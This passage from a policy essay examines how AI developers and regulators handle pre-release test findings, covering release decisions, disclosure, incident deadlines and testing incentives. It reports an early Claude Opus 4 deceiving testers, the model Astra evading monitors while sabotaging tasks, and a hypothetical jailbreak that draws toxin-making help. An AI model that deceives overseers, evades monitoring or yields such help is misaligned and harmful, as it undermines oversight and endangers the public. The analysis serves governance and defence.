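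The case also shows that a company can set a threshold without deciding how it will respond when a model reaches it. OpenAI's 2025 framework defined a Critical model but contained no standard for the safeguards such a model would need. The company worked out those safeguards while Astra was waiting for release, and then judged that it had met them. That judgment may have been correct, but a standard that a company writes at that stage is much weaker than one it published a year earlier.

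Outside testers have also influenced releases. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had advised against releasing an early version, even internally, because it so readily deceived people in tests. Anthropic trained the model further and released a later version. In April 2026 it kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of the model's hacking skill. Selected partners could use it, through a programme called Project Glasswing, to find flaws in important software before attackers had anything similar.

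Outsiders can rarely tell how much a finding affected a release. They don't know when the company originally planned to release the model or whether it would have changed the model anyway. A limited release may also reflect a shortage of computing power or a wish for publicity. A company has good reason to announce that it delayed a model for safety, but it may never tell anyone that it abandoned a dangerous one. The published cases therefore show that findings can change releases, but not how often they do.

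A regulator could learn more by asking the company for its planned release date and safeguards before the final tests begin, then comparing them with what the company did after it had the results.

### Models released with known weaknesses

Developers also release models after testers have found serious weaknesses in them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 although the UK AI Security Institute expected further work to uncover more universal jailbreaks. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, relying on other safeguards to make up for its weaker resistance to prompt injection.

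OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the day Astra was released, reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol and less likely to write incriminating information in its reasoning. When OpenAI told Astra to evade the company's monitors while sabotaging certain tasks, it sometimes succeeded. This is awkward because monitoring is one of the three main safeguards that OpenAI's plan for more capable models depends on.

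OpenAI argued that the evasion occurred largely when testers asked for it, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions in other tests. The argument is reasonable, though Apollo didn't consider Astra's good behaviour in its own tests strong evidence. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the finding prominently, since outsiders can dispute a risk only if they know about it.

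Disclosing a risk is still a poor substitute for reducing it, especially when the risk falls on people who aren't customers. A bank that reads OpenAI's overview can limit what Astra may do on its systems. Other people whom a misused or misaligned model might harm mostly won't have read the overview, and they had no say in the decision to release the model.

### One finding from discovery to closure

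Suppose an outside team is testing a model a month before its planned release. After seven hours, one tester finds a jailbreak that gets the model to answer eight out of ten requests about making a known toxin.

The company first has to judge how serious the finding is. Two biologists check the answers and find that six are accurate, including advice a novice would struggle to find online about fixing a failed step. The company's monitoring raised an alert only after the last answer. The safety team rates the finding as serious and blocks the release until someone formally closes the finding.

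Next, the company names an owner with a deadline and the authority to demand engineers' time. The head of safeguards is a better choice than the head of product, whose success depends on launching on time. The Code addresses this conflict at a higher level by recommending that the executives who run research and products also manage the risks, while a separate executive with no such business role monitors how they do it.

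The engineers train the filter on several hundred variants of the attack and change the monitoring so that it can close an account after the first suspicious request. The original jailbreak no longer works. Closing the finding now would be careless, so the company asks a second team, which had no part in the repair, to spend 20 hours attacking the new version. After 15 hours the team finds a different jailbreak, which works on three of the ten requests. The team tries it from 30 accounts, and the monitoring closes 20 of them before the team gets a useful answer.

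Each account therefore has about a one in three chance of getting through. If the chances are independent, an attacker with five accounts has about an 87 per cent chance of succeeding with at least one (1 − (2/3)^5). The repair slows the attack but doesn't stop a patient attacker. The company decides to give detailed answers about toxins only to laboratories it has vetted and to release the model for everything else. The second team tests that restriction too.

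The safety executive then recommends the release in writing, and the chief executive signs the decision. The board's risk committee receives both documents, along with any objections from staff. The company describes the finding and the remaining risk in its report to the AI Office. It also tells the testers what it did and sends the attack to other developers whose models may have the same weakness. When the owner closes the finding, they record a date for the next test and list the changes, such as a new filter, that would reopen it.

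Companies don't always complete the retest. The UK institute couldn't verify OpenAI's repair to GPT-5.5, and still no one outside the company has confirmed that it worked.

### Telling the public, regulators and others with the same flaw

A regulator needs the full evidence, including the attack itself, to judge whether a repair was adequate. The public needs to know what kind of harm was possible, how serious it was and what remains unresolved, but seldom needs the working attack. The Code roughly follows this distinction, since developers give the AI Office a nearly unredacted report and publish at most a summary.

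The Code also protects outside evaluators who study a model after its release and want to publish. If they follow certain rules, a signatory may not retaliate against them and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of a finding. The delay may be longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. Six weeks is long enough for many repairs, but a company could misuse the exception for a flaw it doesn't know how to fix. The regulator should probably decide when the exception applies.

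A flaw found in testing may also affect other organisations, which would then need to hear about it before the public does. During tests, Astra found and used two previously unknown software vulnerabilities, and OpenAI began reporting them to the software's maintainers. OpenAI is also working with other companies on a common system for rating the severity of jailbreaks, which would help a developer decide how quickly to respond to a competitor's warning.

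On 5 December 2026, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* announced that each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms or publish their methods, and said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

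Withholding the methods was sensible because millions of organisations may have to replace a weak encryption method, whereas a developer can repair its own filter in days. The two companies don't plan to finish moving to newer standards until the first half of 2027. But secrecy has drawbacks. Organisations can't easily tell which of their systems to replace first, and Bitcoin's price fell sharply on the news. Other governments depend on the United States for the details, and some may worry that American spies will exploit the weaknesses before everyone has repaired them.

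Outsiders would normally have to take such a claim on trust. But Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that this discovery was new and valid, The Record reported in December. Developers could handle other dangerous findings the same way, by having a second competent body check the evidence in confidence and publish its conclusion. They should also set a date for reviewing what remains secret, so that nobody withholds a method long after the repairs are complete.

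### Deadlines for reporting incidents

Laws set strict deadlines for reporting incidents but define incidents differently. The table combines the Code's deadlines with those that Kodama and Chen give for the two states.

| Rules | Event | First report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | 5 days |
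| EU Code | A person's death | 10 days |
| EU Code | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |
| California | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California | Incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code's deadlines run from when the company learns that its model was involved, and California's run from when it discovers the incident. Short deadlines let authorities warn other potential victims, but early reports often contain mistakes. The Code therefore requires the basic facts first and the root cause later. The company must update the authorities at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

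The Code and California's law differ most on stolen weights. Under the Code, a developer must report the theft within five days. California's clause on weights applies only if the unauthorised access leads to death or injury, so a developer might have no duty under that clause to tell the state about a theft that has hurt nobody. This is a serious gap, and the theft itself should count as an incident, because the harm could come months later, when the weights have spread too widely to contain.

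A weakness that testers find before it harms anyone usually isn't an incident under either set of rules. If a red team gets instructions for a toxin or copies a dummy weights file, nobody has suffered a loss. California also excludes deceptive behaviour in tests that the developer designed to provoke it. This is sensible, because otherwise the companies that test most for deception would have to file the most reports. But a test that does real damage can count as an incident. The Code's five-day deadline covers cyberattacks, so it would probably apply if a model under test broke into another company's systems.

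In the EU, test findings reach the AI Office more slowly. A company must include them in its pre-release report or in a later update. It must send an update within five business days of finishing it, but the Code sets no firm deadline for finishing. California requires only summaries of risk assessments. Singer and colleagues argue that the state needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The government should also receive the most serious test findings, since waiting for harm defeats much of the purpose of testing.

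A law could require a confidential report within, say, ten days when testers have shown that they can get help with causing a catastrophe from a model already in public use, or can reach its real weights. Minor findings could wait for a regular summary, so that officials would be less likely to overlook the few serious ones among thousands of reports of jailbreaks that produce only bad language.

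### Whether a duty to report discourages testing

A duty to report findings may discourage companies from looking for flaws. A company that tests thoroughly will find more flaws than one that barely tests, and so face more questions from regulators, more delays and perhaps lawsuits that use its own reports as evidence. Thresholds that stop a release create the same incentive, because managers may prefer not to run a test that would trigger them.

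It is unclear how strong this effect is among AI developers. Companies also have reasons to look for flaws, since one they miss could cause an expensive disaster. But a company can reduce its testing in ways that are hard to detect from outside, such as giving testers less time or stopping after the first reassuring result.

The most direct remedy is to make the tests compulsory, with a minimum length and level of access, so that a company can't avoid findings by skipping or limiting tests. Another is to require stricter safeguards when results are inconclusive. If a developer must treat a model as dangerous until it can show otherwise, as OpenAI did with Astra in August, it has to test thoroughly to avoid those safeguards. This is probably the better remedy, because it doesn't require a regulator to judge how hard a company tried to find problems.

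Confidential reporting would also help. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and EU law requires the AI Office to protect confidential information. Legislators could extend these protections to test findings. There is a precedent in aviation, where NASA has run a confidential reporting system for American pilots and other aviation workers since 1976. Someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator, unless the case involves an accident or a crime. The system can hide who reported a mistake because there are so many pilots. With only a few frontier developers, an AI regulator would find it much harder to publish lessons without revealing which company they came from.

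Protection from penalties should also have limits, or a company could report a dangerous flaw and then leave it in place. The protection could cover the finding itself but not a failure to repair the flaw by an agreed date. A company that concealed a finding should face a much larger fine than one that reported it late. Outside testers could send their most serious findings to the regulator and the developer at the same time, as the FRONTIER Act would require of licensed verifiers, so that the regulator would not have to rely on the company to report bad news about itself.
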